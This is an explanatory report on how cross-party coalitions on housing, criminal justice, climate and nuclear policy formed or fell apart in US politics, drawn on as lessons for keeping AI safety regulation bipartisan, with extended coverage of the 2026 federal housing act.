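# What cross-party coalitions on housing, criminal justice and nuclear policy suggest for AI safety advocacy

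## What is a cross-party coalition, and how can one tell whether it has survived?

A cross-party coalition is a lasting alliance of people from both parties who support the same policy, often for different reasons. Such alliances are now unusual in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans in Congress vote against each other on almost every kind of question. A few reform movements have still kept supporters in both parties, while others lost their bipartisan support once the public began to pay attention.

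Housing reformers want cities and states to allow more homes, and they include free-market conservatives as well as liberals worried about rents. Criminal justice reformers set out to shorten sentences and shrink prison populations. New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* (2015) reports that Barack Obama's former attorney general, Eric Holder, was by then praising the Koch brothers, major conservative donors, for their help. On nuclear power, Democrats who want electricity without carbon emissions have joined its longtime Republican supporters. Nuclear arms control has rested largely on treaties that need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, so presidents have had to find votes in both parties.

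These histories interest AI safety advocates, who organise to win public rules against serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of control and misuse. They fear losing one party's support altogether. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, an essay written for fellow advocates, argues that if either party came to oppose safety measures outright, there would be little long-term hope of averting these dangers. It lists nuclear arms control and the technical regulation of nuclear power among the issues that largely avoided such opposition, though its author claims no expertise in the subject and the list needs checking against the record. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* uses climate change as a warning. It argues that support from both parties is unstable, that opponents will work to upset it, and that each side needs its own reason to care. *Advice for Activists from the History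 of Environmentalism*, by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that environmentalism became partisan through particular people's choices and alliances, and that this was not inevitable. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators from the two parties might not even manage to introduce a joint AI safety bill before the November election.

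### Two changes in who belongs to which party

In political science, a partisan realignment is a lasting change in the parties' voters and positions. The textbook case is the 1932 election, which began decades of Democratic dominance built on Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Two slower changes set the conditions for coalitions today.

The older one is the sorting of liberals and conservatives into separate parties. Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2014, updated in 2022) traces it with DW-NOMINATE, a method that uses lawmakers' recorded votes to place them on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In the House of 1971–72, the parties still overlapped: 144 Republicans were to the left of the most conservative Democrat, and 52 Democrats were to the right of the most liberal Republican. The House has had no overlap since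 2002, and the Senate has had none since 2004. Across both chambers, Pew counted more than 160 moderates in 1971–72 and about two dozen by 2022.

Sorting is a different thing from everyone growing more extreme, and the two parties got to their present positions by different routes. House Democrats from outside the South scored −0.388 on average in the early 1970s and −0.381 in 2022, which is to say that they hardly moved. What changed was the South. Its Democrats had averaged −0.144, but they became fewer and more liberal until one could not tell their scores from those of their colleagues. Republicans did move, from an average of 0.25 to nearly 0.51, with the southerners among them going furthest. (Scholars dispute whether party leaders or voters led the way.)

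The newer change divides voters by education and by their attitude to elites. It was under way before 2016, but that year's election made it obvious. Hopkins (2026), in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026*, finds that white voters without college degrees split about evenly between the parties at the turn of the century but backed Republicans two to one by the first Trump election. White graduates, once reliably Republican, moved toward the Democrats. Zingher (2026), in *Educational Polarization in American Politics*, uses survey and census data to compare more levels of education. The Democratic share among voters whose schooling ended with a high school diploma fell from 52% for Obama in 2012 to 36% for Kamala Harris in 2024, while among holders of graduate degrees it rose from 58% to 69%. Harris won 54% of voters with only a bachelor's degree, so the usual comparison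 of graduates with everyone else understates the gap between voters with a high school diploma and those with graduate degrees.

In the 2024 survey that Zingher uses, trust in scientists also rose with each level of education. Grossmann and Hopkins, in *Polarized by Degrees*, describe a Republican Party that now represents a backlash against professional experts and cultural progressives, and a Democratic Party comfortable with both. This divide matters to any cause whose case depends on experts' warnings.

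Republicans lost heavily in the 2026 midterms, but the education divide among white voters remained. According to the estimates Hopkins uses, Democratic House candidates won 57% of white graduates and 40% of white non-graduates, compared with 52% and 33% for the party's presidential ticket two years earlier. The gap between the two groups narrowed only from 19 points to 17. The smaller education gap among non-white voters, which had opened over the previous decade, closed.

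Parties in office remain more divided between the economic left and right than Saunders (2026) suggests. *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* holds that the main line of conflict ran between the economic left and right in 1960, but almost wholly between cosmopolitans and populists by 2024. Saunders calls his diagram of this shift a heuristic, and it partly describes voters. But Grossmann and Hopkins point out that party leaders and platforms remain sharply opposed on redistribution, regulation and social programmes. Keith Poole, one of the inventors of DW-NOMINATE, also observed in 2017 that members of Congress had come to vote on nearly every issue along the single liberal–conservative line.

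Sorting made coalitions harder to build by removing the moderates who used to broker deals. The realignment by education has created new opportunities for coalitions, because it put people with quite different instincts about business, expertise and government in the same party, where they disagree with each other. Saunders finds that AI divides the political elites of both parties in this way.

### Compromise and coalition

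People often call any measure with votes from both parties "bipartisan", but the word covers two different things. One is compromise, in which each side gives something up. In the two-year budget agreement of 2015 between the Republican House speaker, John Boehner, and the Obama White House, for example, neither side got the budget it wanted, but both preferred the deal to another round of fighting.

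In this report, a cross-party coalition is one whose members already want the same policy, having reached it from different first principles. The clearest account comes from David Dagan and Steven Teles, political scientists at Johns Hopkins University who studied criminal justice reform for New America, a Washington think tank, and who call such an alliance "transpartisan". New America reported that Dagan, at the launch of their work, contrasted it with a moderate centre seeking a deal and spoke of "true believers on each side reaching similar conclusions". The summary of Dagan and Teles (2015) in *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* gives each side's reasoning. Liberals saw mass imprisonment as the product of structural racism and of firms that profited from it, while conservatives saw big government out of control and stressed that offenders could find spiritual redemption.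 Both concluded that the country locked up too many people. For years they kept their co-operation quiet so that neither side's activists would lose credibility with their own side.

Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016), in *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, also distinguish the two kinds of alliance by how they grow. A traditional bipartisan effort starts with non-partisan experts and centrist politicians and works outwards, whereas a cross-party coalition starts with committed people towards the edges of one or both parties. These people vouch for the idea as properly conservative or properly liberal before it reaches a legislature, so members who vote for it do not have to explain a concession.

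Allies who support a bill for different reasons may still have to compromise, because those reasons can favour different texts, though New America's *How Conservatives and Progressives Will Work Together Next Year* describes liberals and libertarians working together on prisons "without compromising in the slightest". Someone who objects to the cost of prisons can be content once a prison closes, while someone who objects to inequality may want the savings spent on the neighbourhoods the prisoners came from. Reihan Salam, then executive editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*, made a related complaint at the launch of Dagan and Teles's study. He said that a coalition held together by thrift and by low public concern about crime was passing over the places where criminal justice failed worst, the poor and violent neighbourhoods that needed better policing. Such a coalition can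 agree only on the measures both sides want, and there may be few of them.

It may also be temporary. While a compromise is in danger when one side thinks it can win without the other, a coalition of the kind Dagan describes can fail because either partner no longer has its own reasons to support the shared policy. Teles warned in 2015 that rising crime in some cities, protests against the police and anxiety about drugs could divide the two camps again in this way.

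Most attempts at cross-party coalitions do not succeed. Hurlburt and Polimedio compared four, on criminal justice, Pentagon spending, climate change and school standards, and found that only the criminal justice coalition had delivered broad changes in policy. The other three were better at blocking policies than at creating them.

### Salience, the partisan gap and the party vote difference

Salience is how much the public notices an issue and weighs it when voting. It is easy to overstate, because polls that ask about one issue at a time find that people care about most of them. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more said the same of government corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centres,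 so the answers don't show how many voters had safety in mind.

Cross-party agreement is easier on issues that get little public attention. Dagan and Teles attribute much of the opening for criminal justice reform to the declining salience of crime. A coalition that looks solid while an issue has low salience has not yet faced its hardest test, which comes when the issue attracts public attention.

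The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who hold a view. Pew Research Center found in 2012 that the gap across more than 40 political values had nearly doubled in 25 years. The gap can widen even when support for a policy grows in both parties. Hurlburt and Polimedio cite polls showing that support for easing drug sentences rose from 41% to 48% among Republicans and from 48% to 66% among Democrats between 2001 and 2014, so the gap grew from 7 points to 18. By contrast, overall support for a fence along the whole Mexican border had changed little by 2015, but it had risen among Republicans and fallen among Democrats. Interpreting the gap therefore requires figures for each party over time.

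The party vote difference applies the same measure to legislators. It is the difference between the percentages of each party voting yes on a bill. If a chamber has 50 members from each party, and 45 from the first party (90%) and 40 from the second (80%) vote for a bill, the difference is 10 points. If 48 (96%) and 3 (6%) vote for another bill, the difference is 90 points. Both bills pass, with 85 and 51 votes, so a list of enacted laws would not show how much their party support differed.

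*On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting* explains why this measure, which political scientists call the Rice index of party difference, cannot gauge party pressure. The index rises when leaders press reluctant members to vote the party line, but also when members of a party agree with one another. In the invented chamber, all 47 members of the second party who voted no may have disliked the bill, or 20 of them may have liked it but been afraid to vote for it. A low figure can also mislead, because if 25 members of each party vote yes, the difference is zero but the bill still lacks a majority. The index covers only bills that come to a vote, and the Senate's AI safety talks had not produced such a bill when Everett and Gold wrote.

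### Four tests of survival

Four tests together come closer than any single figure to settling whether a coalition has survived. The tests are whether the partisan gap among voters stays small, whether the party vote difference stays low, whether politicians can dissent from their party without punishment, and whether the policy lasts when power changes hands.

The test of dissent is needed because vote counts don't show whether members voted out of conviction or fear. Punishment used to come mainly from committee chairs and party elders. Hurlburt and Polimedio describe how donors, ideological groups and, especially on the right, media figures took over this role, until elected officials believed they could lose their jobs for crossing them. If a member broke with the party on the issue and kept their seat, donors and committee post, that is evidence that the party tolerates dissent. A lack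 of punished dissenters proves little by itself, because members may be too afraid to dissent.

Durability is in some ways the most demanding test, and the one reformers care about most. AI Impacts found that partisanship left environmental policy dependent on executive action, which fluctuated. A new test of durability has just begun. Democrats regained control of Congress in November (*CBS News exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections*, 2026), while Donald Trump remains president. Still, a law can outlive the alliance that passed it merely because repeal is hard. A minority can block change at many points in American government, which protects old laws as well as obstructing new ones.

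A policy can therefore pass one test and fail another. The Common Core, shared school standards developed by experts and governors of both parties, failed badly among politicians. Conservative media figures attacked it, left-wing activists followed, governors reversed themselves, and seven state legislatures overturned or suspended it. Yet when Hurlburt and Polimedio wrote, 42 states and the District of Columbia were still using the standards, and several other states had adopted nearly the same ones under another name. Opponents had never agreed on a replacement. Drug sentencing is a milder case. The partisan gap among voters more than doubled, but over roughly the same period reformers won sentencing changes in 31 states.

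The campaign to cut Pentagon spending was defeated by agreement between the two parties. From 2011 it brought progressives together with Tea Party conservatives, the anti-spending wing of the Republican Party, and its members claimed some of the credit for four years of falling defence budgets. In 2014 the rise of the Islamic State and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made security a prominent issue again. Defence hawks in both parties then restored much of the money, and the leaders of both parties pressed their members to go along. A count of votes by party might have shown little sign of the coalition's defeat, because the parties had not split from each other.

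## How does an issue become a mark of party identity?

A position is a party identity marker when people treat it as a sign of which party someone belongs to, whatever its merits. Few issues ever become markers. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) observes that most issues, most of the time, interest only specialists and the people directly affected. Its theory of "issue evolution" explains how an occasional issue gains wider attention and changes which voters belong to which party.

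### From party leaders to voters

According to the theory, this happens in four steps, always in the same order. First, the leaders of the two parties move apart on an issue. Second, voters notice that the parties now differ. Third, some voters care enough about the difference to like one party more and the other less. Fourth, the parties' supporters come to hold different views, at first because some people switch parties and later because new voters join the party that shares their view.

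Carmines and Stimson tested this on racial desegregation, using roll-call votes in both chambers from 1945 to 1980 and 15 surveys of voters. At the start of that period, Republicans in Congress were the more liberal party on race. This began to change after the 1958 elections, when liberal Democrats took Senate seats from northern Republicans who had been liberal on race. Voters were slow to notice. When interviewers asked in 1960 which party was more likely to make sure Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7% said the Democrats, 21.3% said the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. The two parties' supporters began to diverge on race only in 1963, when the Kennedy administration took up the civil rights movement's programme.

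To measure the delay, Carmines and Stimson compared changes from year to year. When the gap between Senate Democrats and Republicans grew by one point on a scale of racial liberalism, the gap between the parties' voters grew by 0.23 points on a separate scale four years later. House votes also helped predict voters' views two years later. But once the model included how warmly racial liberals and conservatives felt towards each party, votes in Congress added nothing to the prediction. This result fits the idea that leaders change voters' allegiances only by first changing how voters feel about the parties.

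The four-year delay comes largely from one turn of events, and leaders moving first does not prove that they caused the change. Carmines and Stimson do not think that leaders control the process either, because politicians send out many signals, voters ignore most of them, and which issue will catch on is "almost unknowable" beforehand. Division can also keep growing after attention to an issue fades, as it did on race between the two parties' supporters during the 1970s.

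Saunders, who has made this case with the political scientist Alan Abramowitz since 1998, thinks the account overstates leaders' influence. In his view, leaders made the choice between the parties clear, and voters who already had consistent convictions moved to the party that matched them. *Policy basis of group sentiments*, a study of how people come to like or dislike social groups, cites evidence that views on culture-war issues can cause party identity as well as follow from it. If leaders matter more, they will determine how voters divide on a new issue such as AI, but if convictions matter more, voters will divide according to what they already believe about technology and regulation, whoever is in office.

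### What a party's endorsement does

Voters can also keep their party and change their view of an issue in response to a party cue, which is a signal from the party's leaders about which side the party is on. Voters get these cues from news coverage, sometimes from a single line about who supports a bill and who opposes it.

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen measured how much a party's endorsement affects support for a policy. He gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, chosen for their strong views on welfare, what looked like a newspaper report about a state welfare proposal. Some read about a programme as generous as any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and a guaranteed job when benefits ended after eight years. Others read about a very harsh programme, which paid $250 a month for at most 18 months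 in a lifetime. For each programme, Cohen also varied whether the plan was described as backed by 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour), liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats backed the plan and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. The plan's generosity had no comparable effect. With Republican backing, conservatives even rated the lavish plan higher (6.13) than the harsh one (4.86).

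In a second experiment, liberals who were not told where the parties stood preferred the generous plan to the harsh one, by 4.75 to 3.31. With party labels, they preferred a harsh plan from Democrats (5.00) to a generous one from Republicans (3.20). The labels swayed students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare as much as the rest. In a third experiment, conservatives saw both plans side by side, and party labels reversed their preference too. Those who saw labels reported reading as carefully as students who did not, and remembered about as many details, so laziness does not explain the result. Cohen's fourth experiment traced the effect to changes in what people assumed the plan would do and which moral values they thought it served. Yet when he asked students what had shaped their opinions, they credited the plan's details and their own philosophy of government, and put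 the parties' views last.

Cohen's subjects were committed partisans judging an invented plan, and the report they read also quoted politicians arguing about it. When he removed the arguments and told liberals only that Democrats opposed the generous plan, their support still fell from 5.20 to 4.07, a somewhat smaller drop than in the second experiment. Cohen also expects party cues to matter less on issues whose moral meaning is already settled, such as abortion or the death penalty. Party leaders have more influence over opinion when a subject is new and technical.

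Something similar happens outside the laboratory. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa) treated two real welfare reforms in Finland as a natural experiment and found that voters' preferences shifted in response to measures their own party had initiated. Finland has many parties, so the effect may be a different size in the United States.

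Better information may give people some protection against party cues. *Policy over party* (NOMIS Foundation, 2026) describes research by Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, which found that people with clear information about a policy were less likely to let party cues determine their opinions. Encouraging people to think harder made no measurable difference. But Cohen's students followed their party even though they had the policy details, so advocates can't count on a good explanation to overcome a party cue.

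### When a president takes a side

The most visible party cues come from the president. In *Beyond Ideology* (2009), the political scientist Frances Lee argued that members of Congress also fight as teams over issues on which they don't deeply disagree. Her article *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) explains why presidents make this worse. A president is a party's most prominent leader, so a presidential success helps that party's members of Congress, while their opponents gain little and may be hurt by it.

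Lee collected 8,600 Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. Nearly 4,000 concerned matters that ought to have attracted support from both parties, such as a mission to Mars. These votes split along party lines a third of the time when the president was not involved and more than half the time when the president took a stand, according to a passage from Ezra Klein's *New Yorker* article on her work, reproduced by Longreads.

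Lee found that the parties were further apart on items from the president's agenda even after controlling for the content of each vote, which she did because presidents may choose subjects on which the parties already disagree. Many votes on those items still did not split the parties, so a president's support raises the risk to a coalition without making a break certain. Trump's refusal to sign the housing law is a recent test of the effect of a president's displeasure.

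Members also seem to dissent less when their own party holds the White House. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) counts how often members break with their party on votes in which most of one party opposed most of the other. Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, the House Republican who dissents most often, did so on 28.1% of these votes in 2024, under Joe Biden, and 18.9% in 2025, under Trump. The rate for Mike Lawler of New York fell from 18.6% to 9%. The House voted on different bills in the two years, which may account for some of the drop.

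### Does low attention protect agreement?

If leaders divide the parties by taking public positions, a bill may do better when no leader has a reason to take a position on it. In 2021, Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued, under the name "Secret Congress", that Congress passes a good deal of bipartisan legislation on subjects that get little coverage, because neither party expects to gain from fighting over them. Publicity, especially from a president, can spoil such a bill's chances.

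Party-line votes reached a record share in 2025, but votes on the president's nominees inflated the figure. Roll Call found that 85.3% of roll-call votes that year set the two parties' majorities against each other, compared with the previous record of 74.6% in 2023. Nominee votes made up 338 of the 577 party-line votes that Senate Republicans won, and another 86 were part of the long budget process behind a single tax-cutting law.

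By contrast, Curry and Lee's *Non-Party Government* examined votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2016 and found that the coalitions that passed laws in recent Congresses were nearly as bipartisan as those of the 1970s. In the Niskanen Center interview *Compromise still works in Congress and with voters*, Curry and Lee said that majority parties succeeded on about half of their agenda items in an average Congress. Maryland Today's *Majority Party Rules?* reports that, of 254 priorities over 30 years, majorities achieved only 10 without support from the minority party's members and top leaders.

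These findings show that laws usually need votes from both parties, but not that low attention produces those votes. Reporters like conflict, so a bill may get little coverage because both parties favour it. A better test is to follow one issue before and after it becomes prominent.

Even if keeping an issue quiet does protect agreement between the parties, it can also help the industry being regulated. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in several European countries and Japan for *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He argued that when voters are not paying attention, politicians defer to those with the most expertise and the steadiest lobbying, usually the managers of the companies concerned. Business loses much of this advantage once the public begins to care. A campaign to restrict an industry may therefore keep support in both parties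 by staying quiet, but still lose the main provisions of its bill.

Keeping an issue quiet also tends to limit how much a coalition can change. A large reform takes money or freedom from somebody, and the losers can draw attention to it by appealing to the public or to a party's leaders. Politicians also have little reason to spend time on something few voters have noticed. Maryland Today notes that few significant laws pass on party-line votes, so big bipartisan reforms are possible, but they are unlikely to go unnoticed.

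### How climate change became partisan

In 1997 about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. Most of that gap opened because more Democrats came to think so, though the share of Republicans who did also fell.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used automated analysis of news coverage to measure what might have influenced it. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, went with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. This suggests that Republicans were reacting against Democratic politicians more than they were following their own. Because polls and news coverage can only show that the two moved together,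 Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans. They recruited them through Amazon's marketplace for paid online tasks, whose workers are not a cross-section of the country.

Climate science is hard for most people to judge for themselves, so they take signals from their party and the media they prefer, as *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains. This does not happen with every scientific question. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that the amount of political news conservatives consumed was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. People presumably learn what to think about evolution at home or in church, where changes in politicians' rhetoric matter less.

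Environmental advocates caused some of their own difficulties. AI Impacts concludes from their history that advocates should keep allies in both parties, keep courting a party that begins to drift away, stay with the core issue, and avoid flawed proposals that give opponents something to rally against. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, is an example of such a proposal. It set binding limits only for rich countries. Many environmental groups supported it even though the Senate had resolved by 95 votes to 0, months before negotiators finished the treaty, that the United States should not sign such an agreement.

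Much else was outside advocates' control. Coal and oil companies had strong reasons to pay for opposition, and the parties were sorting by ideology anyway. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, finds that lawmakers' attention to climate change followed news stories and outside events. Advocates also could not easily turn away a supporter like Al Gore, who did as much as any politician to make the subject known but was also a Democratic vice-president and then the party's candidate for president. If Merkley and Stecula are right, his kind of leadership won over Democrats while putting Republicans off.

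Support for climate legislation soon became politically dangerous for Republicans. In 2008 their presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. When the House passed a similar bill in 2009, 83% of Democrats and 5% of Republicans voted for it. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a conservative congressman from South Carolina who wanted a carbon tax, lost his party's primary runoff by more than two to one. His defeat gave other Republicans little encouragement to follow his example, though climate was not the only complaint against him, since he had also voted for the unpopular bank rescue of 2008.

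### Four explanations for the cases to decide between

Climate change became prominent, gained a Democratic champion, involved science that few people could check, and had advocates who made mistakes. One case cannot show which of these mattered most.

If attention itself breaks coalitions, any coalition should split once the public takes notice. A coalition that kept both parties' support through years of heavy coverage would be strong evidence against this explanation. If leaders' choices matter more, an issue can be prominent and still have both parties' support until a president or a party's leadership claims or rejects it, and the partisan gap should open afterwards.

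The nature of an issue might limit how much party leaders can shape opinion on it. People who face housing costs in their own rent may need less guidance from a party than people weighing a forecast of distant harm. But the nature of an issue can't easily explain a partisan gap that closes while the issue itself stays much the same.

The effect of advocates' own conduct is the hardest to isolate, because groups choose their allies partly in response to what the parties have already done. A movement that starts working mostly with Democrats may be driving Republicans away, or it may be responding to Republicans who had already become less willing to work with it. The most useful evidence would come from campaigns on the same subject, with the same leaders, that chose different allies or demands and had different results.

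## How far has housing reform stayed outside party lines?

Cities and towns use zoning to decide most of what Americans may build. Zoning rules divide a place into districts and set out what each may contain. Many residential districts allow only detached single-family houses. Other rules set how large each house's lot must be (sometimes an acre or more), how many parking spaces a building must have, and which projects need a public hearing. Where many people want to live, these rules keep homes scarce and expensive.

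The YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement opposes NIMBYs ("not in my backyard"), residents who fight new building near them. YIMBYs want cities to allow accessory dwelling units (small homes in a back garden, basement or garage), duplexes and small apartment blocks in neighbourhoods of single-family houses, and homes in commercial districts. They also want smaller lots, quicker permits and fewer compulsory parking spaces. A city council that hears mainly from existing homeowners has little reason to make these changes, so YIMBYs often ask the state legislature to override local rules. Many opponents object to the override as much as to the buildings.

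Each party has respectable arguments for and against zoning reform. Britschgi (2026) points out in *The Gem State Shines on Zoning Reform* that a conservative can support reform in the name of free markets or oppose it in the name of local control. A progressive can support it as a way to bring down rents, or oppose it because it favours developers over existing residents. In *Drive for more housing sparks rare bipartisanship in statehouses*, Sequeira quotes Henry Honorof, who directs a network of pro-housing groups in 24 states. Honorof says the movement's victories come from "urban progressives and rural conservatives and libertarians working together", not from moderates. This is Dagan's kind of coalition, in which committed people support the same policy for different reasons. Because each party is divided, a leader who took either side on zoning would annoy some of the party's own supporters.

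### Two hundred bills in the states

*Breaking Ground* (Kahn and Furth, 2023) is the best early record of how these arguments fared. Kahn and Furth work at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University that favours looser land-use rules. The paper covers about 200 state bills on housing supply during 2023. It excludes bills about subsidies and taxes, as well as California, whose housing law is a subject of its own.

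Montana, Washington, Vermont and Rhode Island all passed ambitious housing packages that year. Vermont legalised duplexes across the state and fourplexes wherever there were sewers. The bill passed the House 135 to 11 and the Senate 27 to 2, with majorities of both parties, and a Republican governor signed it. The most contested bill to pass in Washington required larger cities to allow two, four or six homes on a lot. Almost all Democrats and more than half of the Republicans voted for it.

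Large plans failed in other states. The Democratic governors of Colorado and New York each proposed a sweeping package, and Republicans and suburban Democrats defeated both. In Texas, Democrats preferred local control, and a bill to allow accessory dwelling units statewide failed. Kahn and Furth call the politics "chaotic" because the same party would support a policy in one state and oppose nearly the same policy in another.

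Kahn and Furth did notice that reforms seldom survived the minority party's opposition, even where the majority had enough votes to pass them alone. The bills that did pass usually passed by huge margins. They hypothesize that a united minority frightens the majority's most vulnerable members. A legislator in a swing district who voted for a zoning bill over the minority's opposition would have to defend that vote at the next election, and so may decide not to cast it. If both parties had voted for the bill, nobody could use it against that legislator.

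Rhode Island is the exception. Its housing package passed even though Republicans opposed most of it. But Democrats held 87% of the seats, and few of them had to worry about a Republican challenger. New Jersey fits the rule better. Some Republicans there campaign against state housing laws as a power grab by big-city Democrats, and the Democratic majority had not passed any of its ambitious bills.

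The hypothesis is plausible, but Kahn and Furth concede that they have too few cases for firm conclusions. The cause may also lie in the bills themselves. The Colorado and New York plans were among the boldest of the year, and a plan that would greatly change the suburbs will alarm homeowners there, who complain to representatives in both parties. Suburban Democrats might therefore have voted no even if every Republican had kept quiet.

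### How Montana and Idaho wrote their bills

Montana was the first state under Republican control to pass a sweeping package. Newcomers had poured in during the pandemic, and much of the public talk was about Californians making cash offers for houses. A Montana think tank, the Frontier Institute, published an atlas of local zoning rules, and the news coverage that followed helped to turn the argument from the newcomers to the laws. (Mercatus helped to pay for the atlas, and one of Kahn and Furth's colleagues sat on the task force described next, so they are not distant observers.)

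In late 2022 Montana's Republican governor, Greg Gianforte, convened a housing task force of legislators, think-tank staff and advocates from across the political spectrum, which met for a few months and recommended strong measures. The director of the state's League of Cities and Towns largely wrote one housing bill, although associations of local governments have often led the opposition to such bills in other states. The bill requires each city to adopt any five of 14 listed reforms. It became law with six others, including one that allows duplexes wherever single houses are legal in cities of more than 5,000 people. Most Democratic legislators opposed only one of the seven, which limits people's ability to object late in a project's approval. Proposed caps on minimum lot sizes never got out of committee.

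Vermont's lopsided vote also followed months of meetings, but the participants there struck a bargain. The cities' association wanted to weaken a state law that adds a second review to large developments. Environmental groups wanted to keep that law and override the local rules that stop building in places already developed. The final bill gave each side part of what it wanted. Vermont's reform was therefore partly a compromise rather than purely a coalition, which the vote count alone doesn't show.

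Idaho followed Montana's method in 2025, when a legislative committee spent the months between sessions studying land use. In 2026 the legislature, where Republicans hold a supermajority, passed several of the committee's proposals. Cities of 10,000 people or more must now allow houses on lots as small as 1,500 square feet in new subdivisions of at least four acres. Texas had set its limit at 3,000 square feet. Other Idaho laws let owners put factory-built homes wherever ordinary houses are allowed, override local bans on accessory dwelling units, and let cities permit apartment buildings of up to six storeys with a single staircase. A bill to allow duplexes in single-family neighbourhoods failed in committee.

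Hollie Conde, who lobbied for the Idaho bills, told Britschgi that there was "no rhyme or reason" to the votes. Moderate and conservative Republicans split among themselves, and so did the few Democrats. She said the only predictor was service on the study committee, whose members voted for reform. This is one advocate's reading, and legislators who join a housing study may already be sympathetic to reform. Her account is still suggestive when compared with Cohen's experiments, in which a party endorsement outweighed the details of a policy. Idaho's legislators seem to have had no such endorsement to follow, so the details could influence those who had studied the subject.

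The method has spread. State legislatures passed 124 pro-housing bills between July 2024 and June 2025, up from 40 in the same months two years earlier, according to a Mercatus count that Sequeira reports. This suggests the coalition did not depend on going unnoticed, since it should then have had more trouble as the number of laws tripled.

### The federal law of 2026

Congress then took up housing, with members of both parties eager to have something to show on affordability before the midterms, according to Casey and Jalonick in *House gives final approval to landmark housing bill aimed at lowering costs*. Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), which promotes such reforms, calls the resulting 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act the first comprehensive federal law in decades designed to increase homebuilding.

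The act has more than 50 provisions. It removes the requirement that a factory-built home keep a permanent steel chassis, simplifies federal environmental review for low-impact housing, and orders federal guidelines for apartment buildings with one staircase. It authorises grants for places that change their rules and get more homes built. In the most expensive metropolitan areas, it moves some federal development money from places that build slowly to places that build quickly. It also bars investors who control 350 or more single-family homes from buying more, with some exceptions. Penalties can reach $1 million or three times the purchase price, according to Orrick's *House passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, clearing bill for president* (2026).

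Many of the bill's provisions had sponsors from both parties. The Senate Banking Committee's *Fact Sheet on Final 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* credits the scheme that rewards fast builders to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Other provisions came from one party. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, got a study of work requirements in public housing, and Rashida Tlaib, a left-wing House Democrat, got planning grants. The ban on large investors has nothing to do with zoning, but the fact sheet stresses that it is popular across party lines. The bill therefore included ideas both parties already shared, but it also involved a good deal of ordinary political trading.

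The party vote difference was small in each vote. In the final Senate vote, 42 Republicans voted in favour and 5 against, and no Democrat was opposed, according to the legislation-tracking service Legis1. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 23, 2026* (2026) gives the House figures, and Legis1's *Senate Clears HR 6644 Housing Act in Rare Bipartisan Blowout* covers an earlier Senate vote in March. The percentages below are shares of those who voted, and the party columns leave out independents.

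| Vote in 2026 | Total | Republicans | Democrats | Party vote difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 12 March | 89–10 | 43–9 (83%) | 44–1 (98%) | 15 points |
| Senate, 22 June | 85–5 | 42–5 (89%) | 41–0 (100%) | 11 points |
| House, 23 June | 358–32 | 166–32 (84%) | 191–0 (100%) | 16 points |

For comparison, the difference on the 2009 climate bill was 78 points. The House had also passed a version of the housing bill in May, by 396 to 13. All 13 opponents were Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *Freedom Caucus members rebel against housing bill despite Trump's primary election dominance*, which puts the difference at about 6 points. Republican opposition in the House therefore more than doubled in a few weeks, though it stayed far below the level needed to defeat the bill. In the Senate, Republican Mike Lee opposed the bill for familiar conservative reasons. His office's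 *Lee Votes to Protect Americans from Government Overreach* (2026) objects to growing federal involvement in housing, and to an unrelated clause banning a government digital currency, a ban Lee wanted to make permanent.

President Trump then withdrew his support. CBS News' *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it* (2026) reports that he had been due to sign the bill at a ceremony on Capitol Hill. He refused because the Senate had not taken up the SAVE America Act, an elections bill that would require photo identification at polling places and proof of citizenship to register. But he did not veto the housing bill. Under the Constitution, a bill that the president neither signs nor returns within ten days becomes law if Congress is in session, and this one became law at the start of 11 July.

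ABC News' *Senators celebrate bipartisan housing bill becoming law despite Trump's refusal to sign* (2026) reports that Scott and another Republican, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, praised the law, and that some Republicans did not mention Trump's refusal in their statements. Warren said that Trump "just isn't interested in lowering costs". Both parties still supported the policy, but they were already fighting over credit for it.

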